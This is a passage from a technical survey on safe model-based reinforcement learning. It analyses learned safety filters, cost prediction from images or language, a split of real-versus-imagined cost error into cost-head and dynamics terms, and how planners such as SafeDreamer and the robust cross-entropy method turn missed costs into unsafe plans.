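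where $z'$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. (In training they use a discounted version.) A cost critic adds up future costs under the current policy, while $V$ is the worst score still to come if the robot does its best to stay safe. If the best available actions lead through states with scores of 0.8, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.6, the value of the first state is −0.5. A negative value therefore means that failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It also means that one error by the classifier can change the verdict. If the third state wrongly scored 0.5, the value would be 0.3 and the path would look safe.

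In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, the classifier flagged only step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

How the filter uses the classifier also matters. Nakamura and colleagues compared their latent safety filter with SQRL, which estimates the discounted risk of a future violation, using the same world model and failure classifier for both. Without a filter, the arm knocked over a block in 36% of 50 trials. With SQRL and a strict risk threshold, it knocked one over in 22% of trials but failed to finish the task in 70%. With a looser threshold, it knocked one over in 28% and failed to finish in 4%. With the latent safety filter, it knocked one over in 20% and left no trials unfinished.

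The simulated car that must avoid a fixed circle lets us compare a learned cost with a given one. One filter used the car's true position, the true dynamics and the formula for the circle. The other learned everything from images and safety labels. The learned filter recognised 98.6% of the states from which a collision was unavoidable, compared with 95.0% for the other filter, but it wrongly flagged more safe states. Their fallback policies avoided the circle from 240 and 246 of 250 starting points. This is encouraging, but the simulator's labels were always correct, and the circle was large enough for random driving to produce many collisions.

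Failures were harder to obtain for the bag of sweets. The data contained 1,000 trajectories of random movements, 150 in which a person controlled the arm and lifted the bag safely, and 150 in which a person spilled the sweets on purpose. The researchers labelled the visible failures by hand. In 15 trials with a policy that tended to grasp the bag from the wrong end, the filter reduced the number of spills by 63.6%.

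### A constraint given as an image

A failure classifier learns one definition of failure, and a new definition requires new labels and a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user provide an image of the unwanted situation while the robot is in use. For example, the user of a table-sweeping robot might provide a picture of chocolates in a corner that has to stay clear.

1. The world model's encoder turns the image into a latent state.
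2. A small network, the failure projector, maps that state and the robot's current state to new vectors, in which only features relevant to failure should matter.
3. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, measures how close the robot is to the unwanted situation.
4. A threshold determines how similar is too similar. The researchers set it by conformal calibration, using pairs of images that a person would regard as the same failure.
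5. A safety value like the one above, with the similarity in place of the classifier, determines whether the robot can still avoid crossing the threshold.

AnySafe trains its safety value by drawing random images from the world model's data and treating each one as if it were the constraint, so nobody has to label these images as violations. But it assumes that the user's image resembles something in the data, so situations the robot has never recorded remain a problem.

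The failure projector also needs detailed labels. In a simulation with a car, its training targets came from the true distance between the car's positions in two images. On the real table, they came from the pixel coordinates of the objects in 300 trajectories. From these labels, the projector learns to track position and ignore the angle of the car or the arm. If a user supplied a picture of a broken chocolate, the filter would probably protect the place where the chocolate lay.

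In the car simulation, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe when it used the similarity of raw latent states, compared with 8% when it used the projector. (The published table lists this as a false-positive rate, and its precision figures imply that "safe" is the positive class.) In the experiment on the real table, Agrawal and colleagues trained three fixed filters, each for a different region, and then gave AnySafe an image of a region between two of those regions. AnySafe classified the new region as unsafe, while none of the three fixed filters did.

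### A constraint given in words

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that writing a cost formula requires a designer to know every harmful object in advance, and they let people state the constraint in their own words. One language model shortens the constraint, and another converts the shortened version and a text description of the current situation into vectors. The predicted cost is 1 if the cosine similarity of the vectors is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

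Their agent has no world model. It learns by acting directly in the environment, a grid world or a simulated robot task, so there is no dynamics error. The researchers also trained agents with the same learning method on the true costs. Any difference between these agents and those trained on predicted costs must therefore come from errors in the predictions.

In a grid world with scattered patches of lava, water and grass, the cost predictor had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 89.8%, so for every 100 violations it flagged 98 and raised about 11 false alarms. Agents trained on these predictions learned to be safe, much like those trained on true costs. On some tasks they were safer than the agents trained on true costs, and Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms on risky but permitted actions made them more cautious.

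Replacing the second language model with a simpler network, an LSTM, made the cost predictions very poor, and training on them collapsed. The agent performed well with the same LSTM when it was trained on the true costs. The LSTM could supply the policy with the relevant constraint, but it could not detect violations. Errors in the predicted costs alone made training fail, even though every state the agent saw was real.

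Shortening the sentence also helped. In a layout where the only safe path wound through lava, it cut the agent's average from 6.8 violations per episode to 3.2. Fixed templates turned each situation into text, so the predictor never had to find a hazard in an image, which a world model would have to do.

### Distance in place of an indicator

An indicator cost is the same everywhere outside the circle, whereas a signed distance changes as the robot moves, so each step trains the encoder to represent where the circle is. This helps most when violations are rare, because the robot can record thousands of useful distances, including near misses, without ever entering the circle. The network still has to extrapolate to positions inside it.

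These labels require measuring the distance during training, usually with a simulator or a tracking system. Distance is also an incomplete measure of danger. A robot 30 cm from the circle gets the same label whether it is parked or heading for the circle at full speed, so the agent still needs a critic or a safety value to tell these cases apart. A squared-error loss also penalises a 10 cm error equally at 3 metres, where it is harmless, and at the circle's edge, where it can hide a violation. Capping the distance at 1 metre would reduce the influence of faraway positions on training.

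Using nearness as the cost can distort the agent's choices. Suppose the cost is 1 inside the circle and falls steadily to 0 at 1 metre from its edge. A detour that stays half a metre from the edge for 20 steps has a total cost of 10. A shorter route through the circle, with three steps inside and four nearby at an average cost of 0.5, has a total cost of only 5. The agent would prefer the shorter route, although it is the only one with a violation. A limit of 2 on the total cost would rule out both routes.

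Agrawal and colleagues compared a dense signal with a binary one on the same fixed circle. The filter trained on the dense signal, similarity, misclassified 8.0% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1% for the filter trained on binary labels. Both classified about 97% of safe states correctly, and their fallback policies did almost equally well. The dense signal therefore did not improve accuracy. But the circle covered about 9% of the floor, so failure labels were plentiful. The experiment does not test the case where a dense signal should help most, when those labels are rare.

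The dense signal did provide an adjustable boundary. AnySafe recalibrated the threshold on its similarity measure for circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres without retraining the filter. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively. A classifier trained on one circle cannot be adjusted in the same way, because its score does not measure distance.

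An algorithm can also choose the cost function. Huang and colleagues cite AutoCost, a 2023 method that finds cost functions suited to achieving zero violations. Such a function is selected for the behaviour it produces and may not measure harm, so the designer still has to count violations with the original indicator.

The same separation works for distance. The world model can learn to predict the distance, and the planner can count a step as a violation whenever the predicted distance is negative. The cost limit keeps its original meaning, and every step contributes to training. But the problem with the known circle returns, because a small error in the predicted distance matters most at the edge.

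## Separating cost-prediction error from dynamics error

Suppose a robot's world model predicts a cost of 2 per episode, but real episodes cost 7. Either the cost head scored dangerous states too low, or the model predicted that the robot would be somewhere safer than it really was. The total cost looks the same in both cases, but the first error requires more violations to learn from, or better use of them, while the second requires better predictions of movement. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question how much of the gap between real and imagined returns comes from each part of the model.

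### An exact split of the gap

Shmueli and Shperberg prove a formula that divides the gap in cost exactly. It compares two runs of the same policy over $H$ steps, with starting states drawn from the same distribution. In the real run, the encoder infers each latent state from observations, and the environment charges the real cost. In the imagined run, the model predicts the latent states, and the cost head supplies the costs. If $J$ is the expected discounted cost of the real run and $\hat J$ that of the imagined run, then

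$$J - \hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \big).$$

The cost-head term, $B_c(t)$, is the real cost at step $t$ minus the head's prediction, averaged over the states and actions of the real run. The dynamics term, $B_V(t)$, measures how far the model misjudges where the robot goes next, counting only the effect on predicted cost:

$$B_V(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\, \hat V_{H-t-1}(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\, \hat V_{H-t-1}(s') \Big].$$

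Here $P$ is the true distribution of the next latent state, $\hat P$ is the model's, and $\hat V_k(s)$ is the cost that the model and its head predict for the next $k$ steps from $s$. At the last step no cost remains, so the dynamics term is zero.

The formula can be derived by comparing mixed runs, each of which follows the real system for $t$ steps, incurring real costs, and then continues inside the model until step $H$. The expected cost is $\hat J$ when $t = 0$ and $J$ when $t = H$. Increasing $t$ by one replaces the head's cost prediction for one step with the real cost, which adds $\gamma^t B_c(t)$, and takes one more next state from the real system, which adds $\gamma^{t+1} B_V(t)$. Adding these terms over all $H$ steps gives the whole gap. Shmueli and Shperberg use the same telescoping argument with slightly different algebra, adapting it from the simulation lemma, a 2002 result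 by Kearns and Singh on how one-step model errors accumulate.

The cost-head terms in the formula add up to the real cost minus the head's predicted total for the same real states. The dynamics terms therefore add up to the rest, which is the head's total on real states minus its total on imagined states. Scoring the real states with the learned head is enough to measure both shares of the error.

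An agent like SafeDreamer uses a cost critic to estimate the cost after the last imagined step. Shmueli and Shperberg extend the formula to this case by adding the critic's bias at the end of the rollout. With 14 steps and a discount of 0.99, a critic that underestimates later costs by 1 adds 0.87 to the gap.

### A worked example with both errors

Suppose the robot is next to the hazard circle and makes one move, which has a 0.2 probability of taking it into the circle. The model predicts a probability of 0.1. The cost head predicts a cost of 0.5 inside the circle, where the true cost is 1, and correctly predicts 0 everywhere else. With no discounting, the real expected cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 and the imagined expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, a gap of 0.15.

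The real robot enters the circle with probability 0.2, and the cost head's prediction there is 0.5 too low, so the cost-head term is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The model's probability of entry is 0.1 too low, and its predicted cost of entry is 0.5, so the dynamics term is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The table shows the expected cost for each combination of dynamics and cost function.

| | Learned head (0.5 in the circle) | True cost (1 in the circle) |
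|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of entry (0.1) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| True probability of entry (0.2) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The theorem splits the 0.15 gap between the imagined cost of 0.05 and the real cost of 0.20 by correcting the dynamics first and then the cost head. This attributes 0.05 of the gap to the dynamics and 0.10 to the head. Correcting the head first attributes 0.10 to the dynamics and 0.05 to the head. Both splits add up exactly to the gap, so how much error is attributed to each part is partly a convention.

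Correcting only the head closes 0.05 of the gap, and so does correcting only the dynamics. The remaining 0.05 closes only when both are corrected. The theorem's figure of 0.10 for the head therefore overstates the gain from correcting the head alone.

Other analyses use the reverse order. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) averages the evaluator's error over states that the model generates and weights the transition error by the true reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise compares true and predicted costs along the model's rollouts when it extends its safety proof to unknown cost functions. Shmueli and Shperberg's order has a practical advantage, because recorded episodes contain the true costs of real states but not of imagined ones.

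The choice of order matters most when the head fails to detect the hazard, as in a counterexample by Shmueli and Shperberg. If the head scores the circle 0, the predicted future cost is 0 wherever the robot goes, so the dynamics term is also 0. The theorem then attributes the whole gap of 0.20 to the head, even if the model wrongly predicts that the robot can never enter the circle. In the reverse order, if the modelled probability of entering the circle were 0.1, each error would account for 0.10. A small dynamics term therefore does not show that the dynamics are accurate.

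### The bound, and why it certifies nothing

The exact formula needs averages that nobody knows before the policy runs. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore also derive an upper bound on the gap from limits on the two errors. Let $\epsilon_c$ be a limit on the size of the cost-head term at every step. Let $\epsilon_P$ be a limit on the average total variation between the true and predicted distributions of the next latent state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If costs span a range of $c_{\max}$, then

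$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; A\,\epsilon_c + B\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P,$$

where $A = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$ adds up the discounts of all the steps, and $B = \gamma + 2\gamma^2 + \dots + (H-1)\gamma^{H-1}$ first multiplies each discount by the number of steps before it.

For 14 steps and a discount of 0.99, the bound is $13.1\,\epsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P$. The transition error has the larger coefficient because a wrong transition prediction at the first step can change the predicted cost at all 13 later steps, while a cost-head error affects only the predicted cost at the step where it occurs.

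If a policy's imagined cost is below a threshold by at least the bound, its real cost over the same steps is below the threshold too. The bound is useful as a safety margin only when $\epsilon_P$ is very small. With costs between 0 and 1, imagined and real cost can differ by at most 13.1, and the bound exceeds this as soon as $\epsilon_P$ is above 0.16. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows a cost of about 0.33 in a 14-step window. To keep the margin below that, $\epsilon_P$ would have to be below 0.004, even with a perfect cost head.

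Shmueli and Shperberg could not show that their model comes close to this. In their training logs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior was 3.2 to 6.5 nats per agent. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the divergence, which is at least 1.27 here. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. They also estimated the total variation directly by sampling and got 0.66 to 0.77 per agent.

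Even a perfect model would not bring these numbers to zero. The posterior uses the next observation and the prior does not, so the two differ whenever the observation contains new information. The logged quantities are upper limits on the transition error, which may be much smaller.

Total variation also penalises errors that have no effect on cost. Suppose the robot's true next position is uncertain by about a millimetre, and the model predicts a position a centimetre away with the same uncertainty. The two distributions barely overlap, so their total variation is nearly 1, but the cost differs only if the robot is near the edge of the circle. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that poor results often come from a mismatch of this kind, between the one-step error that training reduces and the one the theory requires, rather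 than from errors accumulating.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tightens the usual bound by tracking how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. The usual argument adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. If the total variation is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$, so the misplaced probability cannot exceed 1. For 14 steps and $\epsilon = 0.16$, this reduces the bound from 13.3 to about 7.6. For small errors the two bounds are almost equal, so certifying a cost of 0.33 would still require a transition error of about 0.004.

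The coefficients are also a poor guide to which error is larger in practice. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the simulation lemma that reward error is less severe than model error, which is true when the two errors are equally large, but there is no reason to expect them to be. With a cost-head error of 0.1 and a transition error of 0.001, the cost head contributes 1.31 to the bound and the dynamics contribute 0.083.

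Timor and colleagues derived a similar two-part bound for rewards and tested it on 525 small problems. The bound held on all of them, but the median bound was about 65 times the actual gap. It also assumes that the reward changes only gradually between neighbouring states, whereas an indicator cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the circle.

In a further experiment, they found that reward error fell much faster than dynamics error as data increased. Their fitted curves imply that ten times as much data divides the reward error by about 9 and the dynamics error by only 1.3. Cost heads may not improve this quickly on rare violations, because the rewards in the experiment came from a small random neural network, so every sample was informative. When 1% of steps are violations, most new samples add little information about where the hazard is.

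### Measuring the gap in eighteen runs

Since the bound was uninformative, Shmueli and Shperberg measured the gap directly. They used the 18 training runs whose logs recorded the exact length of every episode. Three runs were of a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines, with a limit of zero losses. The other 15 were of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that two agents control together. The robot incurs a cost while it exceeds a speed limit.

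For each run, they averaged over the last 10% of training. They multiplied the imagined cost per step by 13.1 to get the discounted cost of a 14-step window. For the real cost, they divided each episode's cost by the episode's length and multiplied the result by 13.1. Each row of the table is the average of three runs. The last column gives their estimate of the cost head's bias, converted from one step to a whole window.

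| Task and cost limit | Weight on cost | Imagined | Real | Gap | Cost head's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 0 | Learned | 0.728 | 1.083 | 0.354 | 0.004 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | Learned, starting at 1 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.054 | −0.001 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | Fixed at 1 | −0.011 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | Learned | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | Learned, starting at 1 | 0.092 | 0.281 | 0.189 | 0.000 |
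| HalfCheetah, 25 | Fixed at 1 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

(A weight of 1 makes cost and reward count equally. The head's output has no lower limit, so an imagined cost can be slightly negative.)

The imagined cost was too low in 17 of the 18 runs. In the remaining run, the real cost was only 0.004. With the ordinary learned weight, the imagined cost was 33% below the real cost in StarCraft and 35% below it in HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah figure is less certain because the gap varied widely between runs, at 68%, 23% and 4%.

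The comparison is only approximate. Imagined rollouts start from states in the replay buffer, while the real costs come from whole recent episodes, so the two do not share the same starting states, which the theorem requires. Dividing by episode length also assumes that cost is spread evenly over an episode, although marines may die in quick succession.

To find the source of the gap, the researchers logged both terms on replay data every 50 model updates. They estimated the cost-head term as the average real cost minus the average predicted cost. To estimate the dynamics term, they applied the cost critic to the latent state inferred from the real observation and to eight latent states drawn from the prior, and took the difference.

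In StarCraft, the cost head's bias was about 0.4% of the real cost, and the dynamics term was positive in all three runs, at 0.063 per step. The model therefore predicted next states that appeared to have lower cost than the real ones, which is consistent with dynamics error causing most of the gap. However, the two terms do not add up to the measured gap. Their sum over 14 steps is about 0.82, more than twice the measured 0.354, and in HalfCheetah the same sum is about 0.002, a tenth of the measured 0.020.

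The mismatch arises partly because the critic estimates all future cost, while the theorem counts only the cost of the remaining imagined steps, and partly because the replay data include states from older policies. The StarCraft results support the direction of the dynamics error but not its size. In HalfCheetah, most of the gap has no measured cause.

### What a small average bias can hide

The cost head's small bias is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers measured it on data the head also trains on. A head that minimises squared error can add any constant to its output, so if its predictions were too low on average, raising the constant would reduce the loss. Training therefore drives the average error on the training data towards zero, whether or not the head can tell safe states from unsafe ones. Shmueli and Shperberg's loss is squared error for small errors, so roughly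 the same applies to their head.

The constant head described earlier, which outputs 0.01 on each of the robot's 10,000 steps, has an average bias of zero. It underestimates the cost of the 100 unsafe steps by 99 in total and overestimates the cost of the 9,900 safe steps by the same amount. The StarCraft head is better than this, since agents trained on its predictions lost fewer marines than agents that ignored cost, but its average bias alone could not have shown that.

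In the robot tasks, Shmueli and Shperberg also tracked the head's average predictions throughout training. The average absolute difference from the real cost was between 0.001 and 0.004 per step. In one task, the cost stayed at zero for the first 400,000 interactions, and the head's predictions rose when the real cost did. Each point on the training curves is an average over a batch of 800 steps, so the curves show that the head follows the overall level of cost, but not that it identifies the right steps. They acknowledge that they have not measured how often the head predicts the steps on which a StarCraft unit dies, and they propose measuring recall and the precision–recall curve on held-out episodes.

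Replay data may also lack the states that matter. If a new policy spends 10% of its time in the circle, the constant head's bias rises from zero on the old data to 0.09 per step on the states this policy visits. The 2022 survey describes a second version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this by adding, to the model's error on the recorded data, a term for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data.

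The two kinds of error can also cancel each other. Suppose the model from the worked example gave the robot a 0.4 probability of entering the circle, and the head still scored the circle 0.5. The imagined cost would be 0.20, equal to the real cost, because the cost-head term of 0.10 and the dynamics term of −0.10 add up to zero. Improving either part alone would end this agreement. For example, correcting only the dynamics would reduce the imagined cost to 0.10 and make the model look worse.

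A gap of zero also does not show that the latent state encodes the hazard, because the theorem compares the head only with the average real cost given the latent state. If the latent state does not encode the circle, the constant head can give the correct total cost for the current policy, but the model cannot predict which turn would avoid the circle.

More imagined rollouts do not correct a biased cost head. Timor and colleagues show that independent, zero-mean reward errors only add noise to policy training, and that averaging over more rollouts reduces this noise. A systematic bias that changes with the policy's behaviour remains however many rollouts are used. A head that misses a violation every time has this kind of bias.

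### Tests that isolate each error

The simpler reading of the theorem suggests a direct test, which needs new episodes from the current policy:

1. Choose starting points in these episodes that have at least 14 recorded steps after them.
2. Add up the discounted real costs over those 14 steps.
3. Run the encoder on the real observations, score the resulting latent states with the cost head, and add up the scores in the same way.
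4. From the same starting latent states, imagine many 14-step rollouts with the same policy, and average their predicted totals.

The cost head's share of the gap is the result of step 2 minus that of step 3, and the dynamics model's share is the result of step 3 minus that of step 4. Step 3 also produces a prediction and a true label for every real step, so recall and false alarms can be computed from the same data. In a random environment, even a perfect model will disagree with individual episodes, so only averages are comparable.

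Collecting the real episodes takes the most effort. If each window contains a violation with probability $p$, estimating $p$ with a standard error of $p/4$ takes about $16/p$ independent windows. This means 80 windows for the worked example, where $p = 0.2$, but 8,000 if violations occur in one window in 500. In a simulator, the designer can start more runs near the hazard, but the estimate then applies to those starting points rather than to the policy's usual behaviour.

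To correct the errors in the reverse order, starting with cost prediction, a designer has to apply the true cost function to imagined states. If the cost has a known formula, the designer can decode a position from each imagined latent state and check whether it is in the circle. Otherwise, people could label decoded images. Both methods add the decoder's errors to the result. The designer can measure these errors beforehand by applying the same decoder to real latent states, although it may do worse on imagined ones.

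Safety studies have run parts of this comparison, but none described so far fills in all four cells of the table in the worked example. Lou and colleagues isolated cost-prediction error by leaving out the world model. Kim and colleagues measured how well a probe recognised a spill in real images and how well the model predicted a spill sixteen steps ahead, but they used different classifiers for the two tests.

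The clearest results come from related problems. *DreamSmooth* (2023) tests the reward head of DreamerV3 in Crafter, a survival game that gives a reward the first time a player achieves something, such as collecting a new material. It checks the predictions at the steps where rewards occurred, and counts a reward as detected if the head predicts more than half of it. DreamerV3's head missed most of these sparse rewards, which would have been hard to see in an average over all steps. Smoothing the rewards over time, as described earlier for costs, improved detection for 15 of 19 achievements.

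### When the head is right on real states and wrong on imagined ones

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compares the same learned head on real and imagined latent states. The task is to reach a goal in a simulated space with two rooms joined by a door. The head estimates the number of steps from the current state to the goal, so it measures distance rather than danger. Singh trained it on real images encoded by a frozen world model and tested it on held-out pairs of states.

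With one version of the world model, the head's average error was 12.5 steps on real latent states and 12.9 on imagined ones, a 3% increase. With another version, whose one-step predictions were less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0, a 74% increase. A head that is accurate on real latent states can therefore be unreliable on imagined ones, and testing with only one world model may not show this.

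Singh also changed only the planner's objective. With the more accurate world model, the planner reached distant goals in 26% of trials using the original objective, which minimised the squared distance between latent states, and in 98% using the learned head. The model's predictions were the same in both cases, so its dynamics had not limited the planner. With the less accurate model, the planner reached 70% of goals using a simpler objective based on decoded positions, but only 34% using a learned head. The experiments cover one simple environment, with a single training run for each world model, and the results may not carry over to a rare cost.

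Errors that appear only when the cost head receives imagined latent states instead of real ones are hard to classify. Shmueli and Shperberg's theorem includes them in the dynamics term, but the imagined state may encode the robot's correct position in a form the head never saw in training. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) divides reward error in the same way as the theorem. One part is the reward head's own one-step error, which adds up in proportion to the number of steps. The other comes from giving the head increasingly inaccurate latent states, and its bound can grow with the square of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues put prediction and evaluation in separate stages of their safety loop, but this second kind of error arises when predicted states are passed to the evaluation stage.

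It can also be remedied without changing the dynamics. Singh retrained the head on both real latent states and ones imagined from recorded actions. With the less accurate model, the increase in error fell from 74% to 11%. The retrained head is the one that reached 34% of goals, so retraining did not make it the best objective for that model.

A cost head could learn in the same way, from imagined latent states paired with the costs recorded at the same steps. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, analyses the corresponding error for rewards. He runs the model and the environment with the same actions and adds up the absolute differences between their rewards at each step, so an overestimate at one step cannot cancel an underestimate at another. This error can be small even if the model predicts the wrong states, as long as the rewards match.

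This training could compensate for a consistent dynamics error in the robot's model. If the model always places the robot 10 cm too far from the circle, the head can learn to predict a cost of 1 for imagined positions up to 10 cm outside it. If the model's error varies, the same imagined position will sometimes have a recorded cost of 1 and sometimes 0, and the best output is again an average. The method also needs recorded action sequences that end in a violation, so it cannot help with a hazard that the robot has never entered.

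## How planning turns missed costs into unsafe plans

If the cost head fails to flag a shortcut through the hazard circle, the planner ranks that shortcut highly because it has high predicted reward and low predicted cost. Safety therefore depends on the cost head's errors on the plans that the planner ranks highest, and the average error over all plans is a poor measure of those errors.

### From a 5% miss rate to an unsafe plan

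Suppose the robot's planner samples 500 plans per round and keeps the 12 best, called the elites, to shape the next round. These are the settings in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*. Of the 500 plans, 200 cross the circle. The cost head flags 95% of those and misses the other 10. If it also accepts all 300 safe plans, it classifies 98% of the 500 plans correctly, and the planner has 310 plans to choose from, of which 10, or 3.2%, are unsafe.

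The planner then ranks the accepted plans by predicted reward. If the goal lies behind the circle, the fastest route is straight through it. If all ten missed plans have higher predicted reward than every safe plan, they take 10 of the 12 elite places, and most samples in the next round will resemble them.

That is the worst case for a 5% miss rate. The table gives approximate figures for a less extreme case, in which the rewards of safe plans follow a bell curve and those of missed plans follow the same curve, shifted upwards.

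| Average reward advantage of missed plans | Missed plans among the 12 elites | Chance that the top plan is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 3% |
| One standard deviation | 2.0 | 30% |
| Two standard deviations | 5.0 | 80% |
| Always above every safe plan | 10 | 100% |

The last column matters because the robust cross-entropy method ends by picking the elite plan with the highest reward. If that plan has a missed violation, the method picks an unsafe plan. Lowering the miss rate to 1% leaves only two plans with missed violations among the elites, but in the worst case one of them still has the highest reward.

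A wider search does not help either. With 5,000 samples and the same rates, the head misses 100 unsafe plans, enough to fill all 12 elite places.

The 5% in this example is the share of unsafe plans that the head misses, which can differ greatly from the share of unsafe steps it misses. If a planner rejects any plan with a flagged step, it overlooks a violation only when the head misses every unsafe step in the plan. If a plan has three unsafe steps and the head misses each one independently 5% of the time, it misses all three only once in 8,000 cases.

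Misses are unlikely to be independent, though, because neighbouring steps have similar latent states. If the training data contains no entries into the circle from the north, the cost head may miss every costly step of every plan that enters that way. Once those plans make up most of the elites, the next round contains many more of them, and the miss rate rises well above 5%. A designer should therefore also measure recall on the plans that reach the final rounds, where it may be much lower than on recorded data.

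### Unsafe plans without a missed cost

Planning can also produce unsafe plans even when the cost predictions are right. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned world model. It sampled 150 plans of 15 steps each, in 6 rounds. It still struggled to stay safe on a task with moving obstacles, which they attribute to the short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. The planner could not account for violations after the fifteenth step.

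Averaging the elites can also produce an unsafe plan. Suppose half of the elites pass the circle on the left and half on the right. All of them are safe, but their average goes straight through the middle. In most rounds this does little harm, because the planner scores the new samples and rejects those that cross the circle. However, SafeDreamer's planner draws its final plan from the last fitted distribution without scoring it, whereas the robust cross-entropy method returns a plan it has already scored.

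### What false alarms do to the search

False alarms remove safe plans, so missed violations make up a larger share of the accepted plans. Close to the circle, 440 of the 500 plans might cross it. If the head misses 5% of these, it accepts 22 unsafe plans. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the 60 safe plans, 48 remain, and 31% of the accepted plans are unsafe.

A stricter threshold might reduce the miss rate to 1% and raise the false-alarm rate to 60%. About 4 of the 28 accepted plans would then be unsafe, or roughly 15%. This is an improvement, but the planner loses more than half of its safe options. The loss is worse if the false alarms are systematic. If the head always flags the detour round the circle because it passes a wall that looks like a hazard, the only accepted plans that reach the goal may be those whose violations the head missed.

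When the head flags every plan, the robust cross-entropy method falls back on ranking the plans by their total predicted cost, with each step counting 0.4 times as much as the one before. A plan that enters the circle on the first of its eight steps and leaves at once has a cost of 1. A plan that enters on the second step and stays inside until the end has a cost of about 0.67, so the planner ranks it higher. Postponing a violation gives the planner time to find a safe plan, but it can also take the robot into a position from which no safe plan exists.

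SafeDreamer's fallback also ignores reward, so if the cost head wrongly flags every plan on a safe stretch of floor as unsafe, tiny differences between the head's errors determine where the robot goes.

### How much predicted cost SafeDreamer tolerates

On image tasks, SafeDreamer's cost limit of 2.0 helps to keep small positive predictions from triggering this fallback. How much room the limit leaves depends on how the planner scales its predictions. It accepts a plan if

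$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C_\phi(s_t) < b,$$

where $H = 15$ is the number of imagined steps, $L$ the length of an episode and $b$ the limit. Ignoring the discount, which is close to 1, the average predicted cost per imagined step has to be below $b/L$.

An episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps, which gives the tolerance of 0.002 mentioned earlier. But SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so an episode contains 250 decisions. Huang and colleagues define $L$ as the episode length without saying whether they measure it in simulator steps or decisions.

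| What $L$ counts | $L$ | Tolerance per imagined step | Tolerance over 15 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator steps | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Decisions | 250 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

If the recorded cost of a decision is the sum over its four simulator steps, the multiplier that matches a limit of 2 per episode is 250. Multiplying by 1,000 instead would hold the planner to a limit four times stricter than the stated one.

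Both tolerances are small. A single imagined step with a predicted cost of 1 raises the estimate for the episode to about 67 with the larger $L$ and 17 with the smaller. Even if the head outputs 0 for every other step, a plan with one unsafe step passes only if the output for that step is below 0.03 with the larger $L$ or 0.12 with the smaller. The planner therefore catches many violations that a threshold of 0.5 would miss, if the head's output rises at least a little near the hazard.

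The low tolerance also makes the planner sensitive to the head's output on safe floor. The constant head described earlier always outputs the share of unsafe steps in its training data. With a tolerance of 0.002, the planner rejects every plan while that share is above 0.2%. If a safer policy then adds enough safe steps to bring the share below 0.2%, the planner accepts every plan, including those through the circle, even though the head's output is still the same for safe and unsafe steps.

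A higher cost limit leaves more room for prediction errors but also permits more real cost. When Huang and colleagues varied the limit on two navigation tasks, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero but also tended to reduce reward on the easier task. These experiments used SafeDreamer's background version, which could reach zero cost on some tasks with a limit of 0 but needed more data.

The limit of 2.0 also means different things in the two versions. In the background version, Huang and colleagues compare it with the sum of predicted costs over the imagined steps, which they found brought the policy closer to zero cost than an average did. If that sum covers 15 predicted costs, a limit of 2 allows an average of 0.13 per step, far more than the planner's limit permits.

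### A better search with the same kind of cost model

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* shows how much the planner matters by comparing three planners that use the same type of dynamics model and the same type of cost classifier, an ensemble of decision trees. The robust planner discards every plan with a predicted violation before it ranks the rest by reward. The ordinary cross-entropy planner subtracts a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation. The third planner applies the same penalty to 5,000 random plans, without selecting elites to guide further sampling.

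The table shows the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. The second level of each task has more obstacles.

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Ordinary cross-entropy | Random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

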